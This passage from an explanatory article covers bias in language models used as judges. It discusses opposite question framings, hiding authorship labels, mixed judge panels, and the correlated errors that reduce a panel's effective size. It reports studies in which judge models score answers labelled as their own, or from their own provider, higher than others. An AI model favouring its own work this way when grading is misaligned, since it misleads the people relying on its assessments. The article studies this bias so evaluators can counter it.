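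The same method works for argument counts. Suppose a model lists five points for building the flood barrier and three against. When asked instead whether the town should do without a barrier, it lists five points for doing without one and three against. Each side now has eight points in total, so the lead in the first answer came from the wording of the question.

Opposite framings remove the effect of a model's tendency to agree or disagree, but they can't show whether any remaining preference is justified. For example, all ten models preferred AI-assisted hiring to human-only hiring, which could reflect evidence, their training data or a bias towards AI.

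### Hiding the author

A label can change the score a judge gives the same item. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection of story elements was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 out of 7 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges showed the effect.

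Real model names had a different effect in Ansari and colleagues' study. Labelling each medical answer with the name of the model that wrote it slightly reduced the judges' preference for their own answers, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This may be because the label "your own" is unambiguous, whereas a judge may not recognise the name of its own version.

Hiding authorship removes the effect of the label but leaves any preference for a familiar style, which accounted for most of the bias in the medical study. Filenames have to be anonymised too, because *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that an author's name in a filename can be enough to shift the scores of identical text, though not always in the same direction.

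### Mixed panels

A panel combines the verdicts of several models, which may have opposite biases that partly cancel. Running one model repeatedly averages out only its random variation. In Apollo Research's study, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate single judge, with an average error of 0.90 points, and combining it with Opus 4.8 reduced the error to 0.85. Ranking agreement rose from 0.90 for Opus 4.8 alone to 0.92 for a panel of those two models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These small gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best panels using the same sessions on which they measured them.

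Averaging the scores of judges with opposite biases doesn't always reduce error. Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-5.5 distinguished between the two cases in the table, so their scores would average 4.5 both times, against references of 8 and 2. The average error would be 3 points, the same as for either judge alone.

Members of a panel also make many of the same mistakes. In Apollo Research's study, the correlation between two judges' errors reached 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

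n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 5. Measured values are similar or lower. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 for a panel of ten, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.0 to 2.5 for nine judges from seven model families. Choosing judges from different families helps in some cases but doesn't eliminate shared errors, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it appears.

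A panel dilutes self-preference. If one of eight judges ranks its own answer 1.22 places too high, the panel's average moves by only about 0.15. Excluding the model that wrote the answer removes self-preference entirely, but other models from the same provider should probably be excluded too. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own provider an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other providers did. That figure includes their own answers, but it could hardly be so high unless they favoured the answers of the provider's other model nearly as much.
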